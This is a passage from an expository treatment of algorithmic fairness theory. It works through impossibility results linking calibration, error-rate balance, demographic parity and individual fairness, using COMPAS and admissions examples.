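The number of people admitted depends on a single draw, so if applicants' chances are evenly spread, the office might admit nearly everyone or nearly no one. Once the office has drawn r, it applies an ordinary cut-off, with close neighbours on either side, so the fairness exists only before the draw. Wu and colleagues construct a more elaborate lottery that keeps the overall numbers steadier. In their worked example, there is at least a 75% chance of drawing a rule that gives the same decision to at least 76%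 of pairs within 0.05 of each other. This improves on coin flips, but even such a rule may give different decisions to up to 24% of those pairs.

### What equal groups guarantee

Theorem 4.3 is about groups. It states that under WAE with tolerance ε, a group fairness mechanism with tolerance ε′ keeps the group skew from construct space to decision space at or below

max(ε, ε′) / δ

Here δ is the size of the random shifts that Friedler and colleagues apply to the data to avoid dividing by zero.

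The proof starts from WAE, which puts all groups within ε of each other in the construct space. The mechanism puts them within ε′ of each other in the decision space. Both distances lie between 0 and max(ε, ε′), so they differ by at most max(ε, ε′). This limits the between-groups distance, which is the numerator of group skew. The denominator is the within-group distance, which Friedler and colleagues assume the noise keeps at δ or more.

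The proof's argument about the numerator is sound before the noise is added, but its argument about the denominator is unsound. A random shift within a radius of δ moves most points by less than δ, and two people's shifts can partly cancel out, so the noise does not ensure a within-group distance of δ. The noise also affects the distances between groups, which the proof does not account for. Even if the bound were correct, it would depend on the choice of δ, as group skew itself sometimes does. With both tolerances at 0.01, the bound is 10 if δ is 0.001 and 1 if δ is 0.01.

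The idea behind the numerator still holds. If groups start out alike and end up alike, the process has not driven them apart. Yeom and Tschantz prove a version of this that does not need group skew. They say a model *amplifies disparity* if its decisions differ more between groups than the groups' true qualities do. For yes-or-no decisions about a yes-or-no quality, this means the gap in admission rates is larger than the gap in the share of people who are truly qualified.

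A model that satisfies demographic parity never amplifies disparity, because its gap in admission rates is zero. If WAE is exactly true, the gap in true qualities is also zero, so demographic parity is the only way to avoid amplification, and a perfectly accurate model satisfies it. If WAE is false, demographic parity makes perfect accuracy impossible. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified. Yeom and Tschantz show that under demographic parity, accuracy averaged over the two groups can be at most 100% minus half the gap in qualification rates, which is 90% in this example. An office can reach 90% by admitting only the qualified 60% of group A, and the qualified 40% of group B plus another 20% of that group who are unqualified.

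They also prove that if WYSIWYG is exactly true, a model that satisfies equalized odds does not amplify disparity. For yes-or-no decisions, let t be the share of qualified people whom the model admits and f the share of unqualified people whom it admits. Equalized odds makes t and f the same in both groups. If the qualified shares of the two groups are q_A and q_B, then

admission rate of A − admission rate of B = (t − f)(q_A − q_B)

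Since t − f lies between −1 and 1, the gap in admission rates cannot exceed the gap in qualification rates. This guarantee fails if the records are biased. Suppose both groups are equally qualified, but 60% of one and 40% of the other are recorded as qualified. A model that reproduces the records satisfies equalized odds on them but admits the two groups at rates 20 points apart.

These results undermine part of the 2016 paper's scheme, which pairs individual fairness with WYSIWYG and group fairness with WAE. Equalized odds compares groups, but it makes most sense for someone who trusts the records.

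### One rule for two worldviews

Individual and group fairness do not conflict when the groups are nearly alike by a trustworthy measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues prove that under a lottery satisfying their condition, two groups' admission rates differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between the groups. We can pair the members of the two groups so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, and that average is the Wasserstein distance. Within each pair, the two people's chances differ by at most the distance between them, so the groups' admission rates differ by at most the average distance. Groups that are 0.02 apart will have admission rates within two percentage points of each other.

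Both kinds of mechanism can be unfair when the groups' records are far apart. Friedler and colleagues give the example of two groups that differ greatly in ability and a biased test that exaggerates the gap. A group fairness mechanism gives both groups the same decisions, so the abler group is treated worse than it deserves. An individual fairness mechanism carries the exaggerated gap into its decisions, so the abler group is treated better than it deserves. They conclude that the choice of mechanism must follow from the choice of worldview.

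This example supports that conclusion only weakly, because both worldviews are false in it. The groups differ, so WAE fails, and the test distorts the difference, so WYSIWYG fails. The example shows that each mechanism can go wrong when its assumption is false. Showing that the worldviews conflict requires a single set of records that people with different worldviews could interpret differently, and a proof that no rule satisfies both worldviews.

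Suppose the scores of group A are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the scores of group B are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. Someone who accepts WYSIWYG believes that the scores are accurate. Someone who accepts WAE believes that the groups are equally able and that the test adds 0.5 to the score of everyone in group B. Write A(s) for the chance of admission of a member of group A with score s, and B(s) for that of a member of group B. If people who are truly equal should have equal chances, the two worldviews demand the following:

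- If the scores are accurate, A(s) = B(s) for every s from 0.5 to 1.
- If the test adds 0.5 to group B's scores, A(s) = B(s + 0.5) for every s from 0 to 1.

A rule that meets both demands must satisfy

A(1) = B(1) = A(0.5) = B(0.5) = A(0)

The first and third equalities come from the first demand, and the other two come from the second. So the best and worst members of group A have the same chance. If chances never fall as scores rise, everyone in group A must have that same chance, and the second demand extends it to everyone in group B. The rule therefore treats all applicants identically, which violates richness. The result also covers rules that use lotteries, because the proof is about chances.

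The condition that chances never fall as scores rise is necessary. Without it, the office could admit people with scores from 0 up to 0.25, from 0.5 up to 0.75 and from 1 up to 1.25, and reject everyone else. This absurd rule meets both demands and admits half of each group.

A compromise is possible if the demands are only approximate. Suppose that people who ought to have equal chances may have chances up to η apart. The four equalities above, together with B(1.5) = A(1), connect the worst member of group A to the best member of group B in five steps, so a rule that runs from certain rejection to certain admission needs η to be at least 0.2. The rule A(s) = 0.8s and B(s) = 0.8s − 0.2 achieves η = 0.2. It gives a member of group A the same chance as a member of group B who scored 0.25 higher, so it is the natural choice for someone who thinks that half of the gap is real and the test created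 the other half.

Views of this kind are probably more realistic than either axiom. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes WYSIWYG and WAE as extreme cases, and Yeom and Tschantz define a range of *hybrid worldviews* between them, in which a fraction α of the recorded disparity is real. They propose a matching test, which a model passes if the disparity in its decisions is at most α times the disparity in the records. When α = 0, the test is equivalent to demographic parity. The test is easy to apply once someone has chosen α, but no one can determine α from the records.

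### Who gains and who loses

With yes-or-no decisions, the choice of worldview determines who the office admits. Suppose each group has 100 members and there are 100 places. The office could admit everyone with a score of at least 0.75, or it could rank people within their own group and admit the top half of each.

| | Common cut-off at 0.75 | Ranking within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted from group A | 25 (scores from 0.75) | 50 (scores from 0.5) |
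| Admitted from group B | 75 (scores from 0.75) | 50 (scores from 1) |
| If the scores are accurate | The 100 ablest people get in | 25 people from A displace 25 abler people from B |
| If the test adds 0.5 to B's scores | 25 people from B displace 25 abler people from A | The 100 ablest people get in |

The two rules agree on 150 of the 200 applicants. They disagree about the 25 members of group A with scores from 0.5 to 0.75 and the 25 members of group B with scores from 0.75 to 1. Whichever rule the office chooses, one of these sets of people will have a legitimate complaint if the office has the wrong worldview.

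Friedler and colleagues go further and say that under WYSIWYG, group fairness mechanisms are unfair, which is true in this example. If the scores are accurate, people with equal scores must have equal chances of admission. The two groups' rules must therefore agree where their scores overlap, between 0.5 and 1, so they form a single rule for scores from 0 to 1.5. Equal admission rates then require the average chance between 0 and 0.5 to equal the average chance between 1 and 1.5. If chances never fall as scores rise, this is possible only if everyone has the same chance, except perhaps people who score exactly 0 or 1.5.

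The claim fails if the groups do not overlap. Suppose group B's scores run from 5 to 6 instead, and the scores are still accurate. The office could give a member of group A with score s a chance of s, and a member of group B with score s a chance of s − 5. The groups then have the same distribution of chances, so this is a group fairness mechanism. People with similar scores have similar chances, so it is also individually fair by the definition in the 2016 paper. Many people would still object, because someone in group B with a score of 5.1 has a 10% chance while someone in group A with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance. But the definition places no condition on two people whose scores are that far apart.

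Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two kinds of fairness do not rest on opposed principles. In his example, an employer adjusts a hiring model to interview more women, and a rejected man points out that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. Binns attributes the apparent conflict to unstated moral and empirical assumptions about the decision. The proof above partly supports him. Both demands follow from the principle that equally able people should have equal chances, and they differ only because they rest on incompatible beliefs about the test.

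But people who agree that the test is accurate can still disagree about how to select students, and no further evidence about the test could settle that disagreement. Suppose group B's lead of 0.5 is real but comes only from better schools, an example of what *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* calls *life bias*. Someone who wants to correct for life bias will favour ranking within groups, while someone who wants the students who are most able now will favour the common cut-off.

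Dwork and colleagues discuss a case like this under the heading "fair affirmative action." They imagine a lender who shows each person one of two loan offers, and a minority whose members nearly all have low credit scores. A lender who must treat people with similar scores similarly and also show the better offer to both groups equally often has to give everyone roughly the same odds of seeing it. They propose requiring equal rates between groups and similar treatment within each group, and relaxing the similar-treatment requirement between groups as little as possible. They note that this is also reasonable when comparisons between groups are less reliable than comparisons within them, as when a test has structural bias.

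## Why calibration and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ

The two sides of the COMPAS dispute could disagree even if the records described people perfectly, because predictive parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ. Chouldechova derived an equation that shows why.

### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group in which a share p of the members reoffend. A tool with false negative rate FNR catches a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, so correct flags make up a share p(1 − FNR) of the whole group. The positive predictive value, PPV, determines how many false flags come with them. If it is 70%, there are 3 false flags for every 7 correct ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that the tool flags falsely. Dividing that by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false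 positive rate:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 defendants reoffended and the tool flagged 40, of whom 28 reoffended. The formula gives a false positive rate of 40/60 × 30/70 × 70/100 = 20%, which matches the direct count of 12 out of 60. In a second group of 100 defendants, only 20 reoffended. The tool flagged 20 people in this group, 14 of them correctly.

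| Second group | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Do not reoffend | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

In the second group, the positive predictive value is 70% and the false negative rate is 30%, as in the first. But the false positive rate is 6/80, or 7.5%, instead of 20%. The second group has half as many reoffenders, so the tool correctly flags half as many people and, at the same predictive value, wrongly flags half as many. Those 6 false flags are among 80 people who do not reoffend, while the first group's 12 are among 60.

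In general, if two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors in the formula are equal but the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ unless the tool makes no false flags or no correct ones. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that these are the only exceptions. For example, a tool that flagged the same 28 and 14 reoffenders and nobody else would satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds, despite missing 30% of the reoffenders in each group. However, 17% of the unflagged people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 7% in the second, so an unflagged person's risk would still depend on their group.

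The identity also helps explain the size of the gap ProPublica found. At a threshold of 5, the false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The odds of a new arrest, p/(1−p), were 1.6 times as high, so the difference in base rates alone would have produced a ratio of 1.6. The tool flagged 72% of black reoffenders and 52% of white ones, which multiplies the ratio by 1.4. The slightly higher predictive value for black defendants multiplies it by about 0.85.

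A developer can choose which rate to leave unequal, but equalizing one rate may greatly increase another. Chouldechova calculated that equalizing the false positive rates in Broward County while keeping the predictive value at 59% for both groups would miss about 70% of black reoffenders instead of 28%. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, for example by using a different threshold for each group.

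Chouldechova also shows how unequal error rates affect punishment when a flag brings a harsher penalty. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, people who will not reoffend serve on average 1.5 months more in the first group than in the second, because the first group's false positive rate is 12.5 points higher. She also simulated sentences for the Broward defendants using Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges. Black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants with equally serious charges, both among those who reoffended and among those who did not, except in the most serious category of charges, which had few cases.

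Comparing the groups within a narrower subset of defendants does not avoid the conflict, because the identity holds for any subset. The conflict disappears within a subset only if the groups have equal base rates there.

### The proof for scores

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns probability calibration and the two balance conditions. Its proof starts from the fact that, under calibration, the average score in a group equals the group's base rate, p. If 30% of the people in the group with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, then the sum of their scores equals the number of them who have it. The same is true at every other score, so the sum of all the scores in the group equals the number of its members who have the outcome, and dividing both by the group's size gives the result.

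Let y be the average score of the people in the group who have the outcome, and x the average score of those who do not. The first set makes up a share p of the group and the second a share 1 − p, so

p·y + (1−p)·x = p

which we can rearrange as

x = p/(1−p) × (1−y)

Let x be the average score of people without the outcome, and y the average score of people with it. Calibration requires x to be two thirds of 1 − y in a group with a base rate of 40%, and a quarter of 1 − y in a group with a base rate of 20%. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, which is possible only if 1 − y is zero, so y = 1 and x = 0. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with the outcome must have a score of 1 and everyone without it a score of 0. The same argument works for any two different base rates, so only a score that predicts perfectly can satisfy calibration and both balance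 conditions.

The tool in the example shows how the averages differ between groups. Its flags can be turned into calibrated scores by giving each person the share of people in their group with the same flag status who reoffend. Flagged people in both groups score 0.7, and unflagged people score 0.2 in the first group and 0.075 in the second. The average reoffender then scores 0.55 in the first group and 0.51 in the second, while the average person who does not reoffend scores 0.30 in the first and 0.12 in the second. With imperfect information, some people who will not reoffend look the same as people who will, and a calibrated score has to match how common reoffending is among people who look like that.

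The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to judges as well as software, and to methods that use chance or group membership. It also applies to flags if we treat a flag and the absence of a flag as two scores.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes that the outcome is binary, the base rates differ, and the data do not allow perfect prediction, which means that at least some people have a true risk strictly between 0 and 1. Each group must also contain people with and without the outcome, or x and y would not both exist. Under these conditions, no score satisfies probability calibration and both forms of balance. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, so the conflict does not depend on requiring exact equality.

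If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three requirements. But a more useful score may still fail to meet them. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 40%, and useful data is available for only one of them. In that group, reoffenders score 0.55 on average and others score 0.30, while everyone in the other group scores 0.4. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but neither form of balance holds.

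The proof doesn't need full calibration, only that each group's average score equals its base rate. Matsui Smola and Smola reprove a result by Stewart and others that needs even less, because it also covers average scores that are too high or too low by the same amount in both groups. If the average score is x for people with negative outcomes and y for people with positive outcomes in both groups, and the groups have different base rates p and q, then their overall average scores differ by (p − q)(y − x). Since both averages are off by the same amount, they also differ by p − q. So y − x = 1, which again means perfect prediction.

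The weaker form of calibration, under which a score only has to mean the same thing in every group, is a different matter. Such scores need not be probabilities, so the average score in a group need not be related to its base rate. The theorem can then fail, as in this invented example with 100 people in each group:

| Score | Share who reoffend, in both groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
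| 1 | 0% | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 25% | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | 100% | 5 | 15 |

The base rate of reoffending is 55% in group A and 45% in group B. People with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and that rate rises with the score. Yet reoffenders average exactly 3 in both groups, and everyone else averages exactly 2. Both forms of balance therefore hold even though the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

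The scores in this example still have unequal error rates. If a court flags everyone who scores 3 or more, the false positive rate is 33% in group A and 9% in group B. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a score that means the same thing in every group cannot have equal error rates at every threshold when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The proof replaces each score with the share of people with that score who have the outcome, which gives a new score that satisfies probability calibration. If the old score had equal error rates at every threshold, people with the outcome would have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so would people without it. The same would be true of the new score, so its average among people with the outcome would match across groups, as would its average among people without it, which the original theorem rules out.

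Under the weaker assumption, averages can be equal, but error rates cannot be equal at every threshold. This matters for COMPAS because ProPublica's complaint was about error rates.

Demographic parity doesn't resolve the conflict, because when base rates differ it conflicts with both calibration and equalized odds. For scores, Kleinberg and colleagues take it to mean that the groups have equal average scores. Probability calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the averages must differ. For flags, a tool can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if it flags people who will reoffend and people who will not at the same rate, which makes it useless for predicting reoffending.

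### Accuracy and total unfairness

The theorem says that some unfairness is unavoidable but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation for the amount. They assume only that the score is calibrated for the whole population, so that 30% of all people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, though the share may differ between groups. For a binary outcome, they prove that

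B + C = MSE × (g₁ − g₀)

B measures imbalance by combining the differences between the groups' average scores among people with the outcome and among people without it. C measures miscalibration by combining the differences between the groups' outcome rates at each score. Both are weighted sums that give more weight to outcomes and scores that are common and include many members of both groups. MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. g₁ is the first group's share of the people with the outcome, and g₀ is its share of the people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the *total unfairness budget*.

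The proof uses covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. Across both groups combined, P is the base rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of people with and without the outcome.

1. The covariance between group membership and the outcome is P(1−P)(g₁ − g₀).
2. Because the score is calibrated overall, this covariance also equals C plus the covariance between group membership and the score.
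3. The covariance between group membership and the score equals B plus P(1−P)(m₁ − m₀)(g₁ − g₀).
4. So B + C = P(1−P)(1 − m₁ + m₀)(g₁ − g₀). For a score that is calibrated overall, P(1−P)(1 − m₁ + m₀) is the mean squared error.

In each of the two groups of 100, 70% of flagged people reoffend, so flagged people get a score of 0.7. Of the 140 unflagged people, 18 reoffend, so they get a score of about 0.13. The mean squared error is 0.141. The first group contains 40 of the 60 people who reoffend and 60 of the 140 who don't, so g₁ − g₀ is about 0.24, and the budget is 0.034. Of this, 0.021 comes from the difference in reoffending rates among unflagged people, which are 20% in the first group and 7.5% in the second. The remaining 0.012, allowing for rounding, comes from the difference in false positive rates.

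If a score satisfies calibration in each group and both forms of balance, then B and C are zero. Either the error must then be zero or g₁ must equal g₀, which requires equal base rates. This is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. The identity also implies that a more accurate score has less total unfairness. A fairness adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements.

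In their experiments on the COMPAS data, total unfairness and error both fell as they gave the models more information about each defendant. Several standard methods for making models fairer reduced one kind of unfairness but increased another, and raised the total. These results mostly confirm that their estimates are sound, since the identity holds for any data.

The conclusion about complements depends heavily on what counts as unfair. If a court ignores the tool and gives all 200 people the same score of 0.3, the overall base rate, the budget rises from 0.034 to 0.05. Both balance conditions then hold exactly, so the whole 0.05 is miscalibration, because 40% of one group and 20% of the other reoffend. Someone who objects only to unequal error rates would say that the court has removed all the unfairness, even though the budget rose.

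The total is also a net figure, so a small budget does not guarantee small gaps. If a score is too harsh on one group at some levels and too lenient at others, large errors can cancel out in the sum. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge this and say they do not mean that such cancellation is ethically acceptable.

### Outcomes with more than two values

The theorem need not hold when the outcome can take many values. Elzayn and Goldin give a counterexample, restated here in terms of lending. Suppose the outcome is the share of a loan that a borrower repays, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The lender knows only whether each borrower will repay more than half. It gives borrowers in this upper half a score of 0.75 and those in the lower half a score of 0.25, the average share repaid in each half. One group makes up 90% of the borrowers in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half. Within each half,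 repayment is independent of group membership.

The groups repay 0.7 and 0.3 on average, and the predictions are imperfect for nearly everyone. Yet a score of 0.75 corresponds to an average repayment of 0.75 in both groups, and any two people who repay the same amount have the same score, so calibration and balance both hold exactly. This works because the lender already knows the one fact about repayment that is related to group membership, and the remaining errors concern only differences unrelated to it. A binary outcome doesn't allow this separation, because any uncertainty is about the same yes-or-no fact on which the groups differ.

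Such cases require an unusual pattern of errors. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conflict returns for outcomes with any number of categories if there is a prediction that a person could receive whatever their true outcome. For example, a bank might predict whether borrowers will repay in full, repay late or default, and sometimes predict "late" for borrowers of all three kinds. Suppose each kind of borrower has the same chance of that prediction in both groups, and the borrowers who receive it have the same mix of outcomes in both groups. By Bayes' rule, these numbers determine the share of each outcome in a group, so the two groups must have the same shares. In the lending counterexample, no prediction is possible for everyone, since nobody in the lower half ever receives 0.75.

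Elzayn and Goldin give a different condition for numerical outcomes. The conflict returns if one group's share of the population steadily rises or falls with the outcome, and the average score never changes by more than the outcome does. The lender's score fails the second part because it jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the halfway point. Many real predictions change more gradually, so the conflict will often persist. But the close link with accuracy does not hold for numerical outcomes, because a more accurate prediction can have a larger unfairness budget.

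### Longer lists of criteria

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a particular set of fairness criteria cannot all hold at once. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that no finite list of satisfied criteria can certify that a model is fair. They name their result after the Pokémon slogan "gotta catch 'em all".

In their theorem, a criterion is a function c of a person's recorded features, and it is satisfied if the average of c is the same in both groups. For demographic parity, c is 1 for people whom the rule flags and 0 for everyone else. The functions come from a space generated by a *kernel*, a measure of how similar two people's features are. The kernel must be *characteristic*, meaning that whenever two distributions differ, some function in the space has a different average under each. The theorem states that if the two groups' feature distributions differ and all the criteria on a finite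 list are satisfied, the space contains another criterion that is violated.

The proof treats functions as vectors and represents the difference between the groups as a vector δ. The gap between the groups' averages of any function is the dot product of that function with δ. A satisfied criterion has zero gap, so it is perpendicular to δ. Because the groups differ and the kernel is characteristic, δ is not zero. The unit-length function that points along δ is therefore perpendicular to every satisfied criterion, but its gap is the length of δ, which is positive.

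Suppose half of one group has 1 previous arrest and half has 3, while everyone in the other group has 2. Both groups average 2 arrests, so they satisfy a list whose only criterion is an equal average number of arrests. The average squared number of arrests is 5 in the first group and 4 in the second.

Unlike the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, this one does not require unequal base rates. It shows only that satisfying a finite number of criteria leaves room for others to fail, not that any criteria are incompatible.

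That result only weakly supports the claim that "no list certifies fairness", because the violated criterion may be any function of the features, including one that nobody would regard as a matter of fairness. The violation proves only that the groups' records differ somewhere, which the theorem already assumes. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether such a difference matters depends on the decision. They also note that when the features can take only a limited number of values, a long enough finite list does guarantee that the groups' distributions are equal. In the COMPAS data, just the two best-chosen criteria captured about 90% of the difference between black and white defendants' records, by a squared measure. It took 12 criteria to capture as much of the difference between men and women in a standard income dataset.

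### The assumption about records

In the 2021 version of their paper, Friedler and colleagues place the conflict between calibration and equal error rates within their framework of four spaces. Both criteria compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so anyone who uses them to judge fairness treats those records as the truth. This is WYSIWYG applied to decisions. Friedler and colleagues add that equal base rates, which remove the conflict, are one way of stating WAE for the same spaces. The match is exact for a binary outcome because the base rate determines the whole distribution, so groups have the same true distribution of outcomes if and only if they have the same true base rate.

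Friedler et al. go slightly too far in saying that the impossibility holds only under WYSIWYG. The mathematical result holds for any binary variable, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about where the labels come from. If the records are wrong but true base rates also differ, the conflict exists for true outcomes as well. WYSIWYG allows someone to infer a conflict about crimes from a conflict about arrests. Someone who accepts WAE for crime, and blames policing for the gap between the recorded base rates of 51% and 39% in Broward County, can accept the theorem and still deny that calibration and equal error rates would conflict if the data recorded every crime.

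## Why the most useful decision rule gives groups unequal rates

Fairness criteria also conflict with utility, usually even when base rates are equal. In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked which rule a court should use to prevent as much violent crime as possible without detaining too many people, and how the answer changes if the rule must also give groups equal rates.

### Immediate utility

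A rule d gives each defendant a probability of detention, d(x), that depends on the defendant's characteristics x. The probability is usually 0 or 1, though the definition also covers lotteries. Corbett-Davies and colleagues judge a rule by its *immediate utility*:

u(d) = E[d(X)(r(X) − c)]

E is the average over all defendants, and r(x) is the true risk, here the probability that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released. The constant c, between 0 and 1, is the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, c is 0.25. Detaining someone with a risk of 0.4 then has a net benefit of 0.15 crimes, and detaining someone with a risk of 0.1 has a net harm of 0.15 crimes.

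The benefit of detaining a particular person is the outcome Y, which a court cannot know in advance. But r(x) is the average of Y among people with the same characteristics, so it can replace Y in the formula.

### One threshold or several

Theorem 3.2 of the 2017 paper describes the rule with the highest immediate utility in different situations:

- With no fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c, whatever their group.
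- Under demographic parity, the best rule has a separate threshold for each group.
- Under equal false positive rates, the best rule also has a separate threshold for each group, though usually not the same ones as under demographic parity.

The theorem also covers *conditional* demographic parity, which requires equal detention rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as the number of previous convictions. Under this constraint, the best thresholds depend on both the group and the number of convictions.

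Without constraints, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above c and nobody whose risk is below it. This is because each defendant contributes to the average separately, and detaining someone raises the average if their risk is above c and lowers it if their risk is below c.

Under demographic parity, the court must detain the same share of each group. For any given share, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest members of each group, which means setting a risk threshold for each group. Raising the share slightly adds people at each group's threshold, and at the best share this doesn't change utility. The average of the thresholds, weighted by group size, must therefore equal c. For example, if c is 0.25 and 60% of defendants belong to a group with a threshold of 0.31, the other group must have a threshold of 0.16. With two groups of different sizes, the smaller group's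 threshold is further from c.

For false positive rates, Corbett-Davies and colleagues use an exchange argument:

1. Suppose a rule has equal false positive rates but does not use a threshold in one of the groups. It must then be detaining some members of that group while releasing others who are riskier.
2. Release some of the low-risk detainees and detain an equal number of the riskier people instead. The riskier people are less likely to be harmless, so the group now has fewer false positives.
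3. Release slightly fewer of the low-risk detainees, until the number of false positives is back where it started.
4. The group now has as many false positives as before but more detainees. The extra detainees must all be people who would have committed a violent crime, so each of them adds 1 − c to utility.
5. The group's false positive rate has not changed, so the rates are still equal across groups. Since this exchange improves any rule that lacks thresholds, the best rule must have them.

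For example, releasing 10 people with a risk of 0.1 removes nine false positives on average, and detaining 15 people with a risk of 0.4 adds nine. The court detains five more people and prevents an average of five more crimes (15 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.1 = 5).

The theorem assumes that risk has a positive density everywhere between 0 and 1, so no noticeable share of defendants have exactly the same risk, and every range of risks, however narrow, includes some defendants. The court can then reach any detention rate with a threshold alone, without a lottery among people at the threshold, and there is only one best rule. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider the assumption a weak condition because a tiny amount of smoothing makes any distribution satisfy it.

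The exchange argument also works when false positive rates only have to be within some tolerance of each other, because the exchange leaves every group's rate unchanged. The best rule still has a threshold for each group. If the tolerance is larger than the gap a single threshold produces, the constraint has no effect and the single threshold is best.

Theorem 3.2 does not show that the groups' thresholds must differ. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds could be equal, in which case satisfying the fairness constraint would not reduce utility, but they think this is unlikely in practice.

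### Infra-marginality

A single threshold can produce very different error rates even when base rates are equal. Suppose two groups have 100 people each. In group A, 50 people have a risk of 0.1 and 50 have a risk of 0.5. In group B, everyone has a risk of 0.3. The court detains everyone with a risk of at least 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 30 | 30 |
| Would not reoffend | 70 | 70 |
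| Detained | 50 | 0 |
| Detained but would not reoffend | 25 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 36% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 17% | 100% |

The groups have the same base rate and the same threshold, but group A has a much higher false positive rate because its risks are more spread out. If the court lowered the threshold to 0.2, it would detain everyone in group B and the same half of group A. The false positive rate would then be 100% in group B and still 36% in group A, so the gap would reverse even though neither threshold was chosen to favour a group.

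If c is 0.4, the best way to equalize the false positive rates is to keep detaining the riskier half of group A and also detain about 36 members of group B. Everyone in group B has the same risk, so the court would have to pick those 36 by lottery. The density assumption is meant to exclude such cases. The net benefit falls from 5 crimes to about 1.4, because each added detention prevents only 0.3 crimes on average, less than the 0.4 needed to justify it.

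*Infra-marginality* means that averages over people past a threshold depend on a group's whole risk distribution as well as on the threshold. The people right at the threshold are the *margin*, and how a decision-maker treats them shows what standard applies to each group. A false positive rate also counts people far from the margin. Economists encountered this problem when trying to detect discrimination in human decisions, such as police searches. They could not observe an officer's threshold, so they had to infer it from averages. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that an algorithm's threshold can be observed directly, yet the usual fairness criteria still rely on averages.

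Corbett-Davies and Goel add that the false positive rate is a poor guide to how well a group is doing. Suppose prosecutors start charging many more black people with minor drug offences, and courts release them before trial because they are unlikely to be violent. This arguably harms black people, but it lowers their false positive rate. If courts were detaining 20 of 100 harmless black defendants, and prosecutors charge 100 more whom the courts release, the rate falls from 20% to 10%.

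### Almost every risk distribution

In the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that applying a single risk threshold to everyone rarely gives groups equal rates. Their Theorem 9 assumes that the best threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1, and that everyone agrees on the costs and benefits that determine it. Under these assumptions, for almost every set of group risk distributions with densities, no rule with the highest utility satisfies demographic parity or gives groups equal false positive rates.

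"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. If people can have only a finite number of combinations of characteristics and outcomes, a distribution is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and the set of all such lists has a volume. Something is true of almost every distribution if the exceptions have zero volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area. Distributions with densities form an infinite-dimensional space, which has no natural volume, so Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues use a substitute for zero volume. They find a direction such that the exceptions have zero length along every line in that direction.

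The direction they choose corresponds to moving low-risk people from one group to another. Suppose two groups have 500 members each, with 300 people above the threshold in the first group and 200 in the second. After β low-risk people move from the second group to the first, the shares above the threshold are

300/(500 + β) and 200/(500 − β)

These are equal only if β is 100, which makes both 50%. Demographic parity therefore holds at no more than one point on each line, and a single point has zero length. The proof for false positive rates is almost the same, but counts only people who would not have the outcome. The constant in the paper at this step should be 1 − t/2, where t is the threshold, not t/2, but the error does not affect the conclusion.

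The theorem shows that exact parity would be a coincidence, but not how large the gap between groups is or what would be lost by closing it. It also applies only to exact parity. If the two rates only have to be within five percentage points of each other, any β from 76 to 123 satisfies the requirement, so the exceptions no longer have zero length. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues say that the spirit of their critique extends to approximate criteria, but Theorem 9 itself does not.

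Determining whether a real population is one of the exceptions requires data. Two large groups formed by coin flips would have nearly identical risk distributions, so a single threshold would give them nearly equal rates. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues expect other groups, such as races, to have different risk distributions because these groups differ in many social and economic ways.

### The costs in Broward County

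To estimate the losses from imposing fairness criteria in practice, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County. Their outcome was arrest for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own risk model on all available information except race, partly because COMPAS scores are coarse, and compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. They prove that fixing the number of detainees is equivalent to choosing a value of c.

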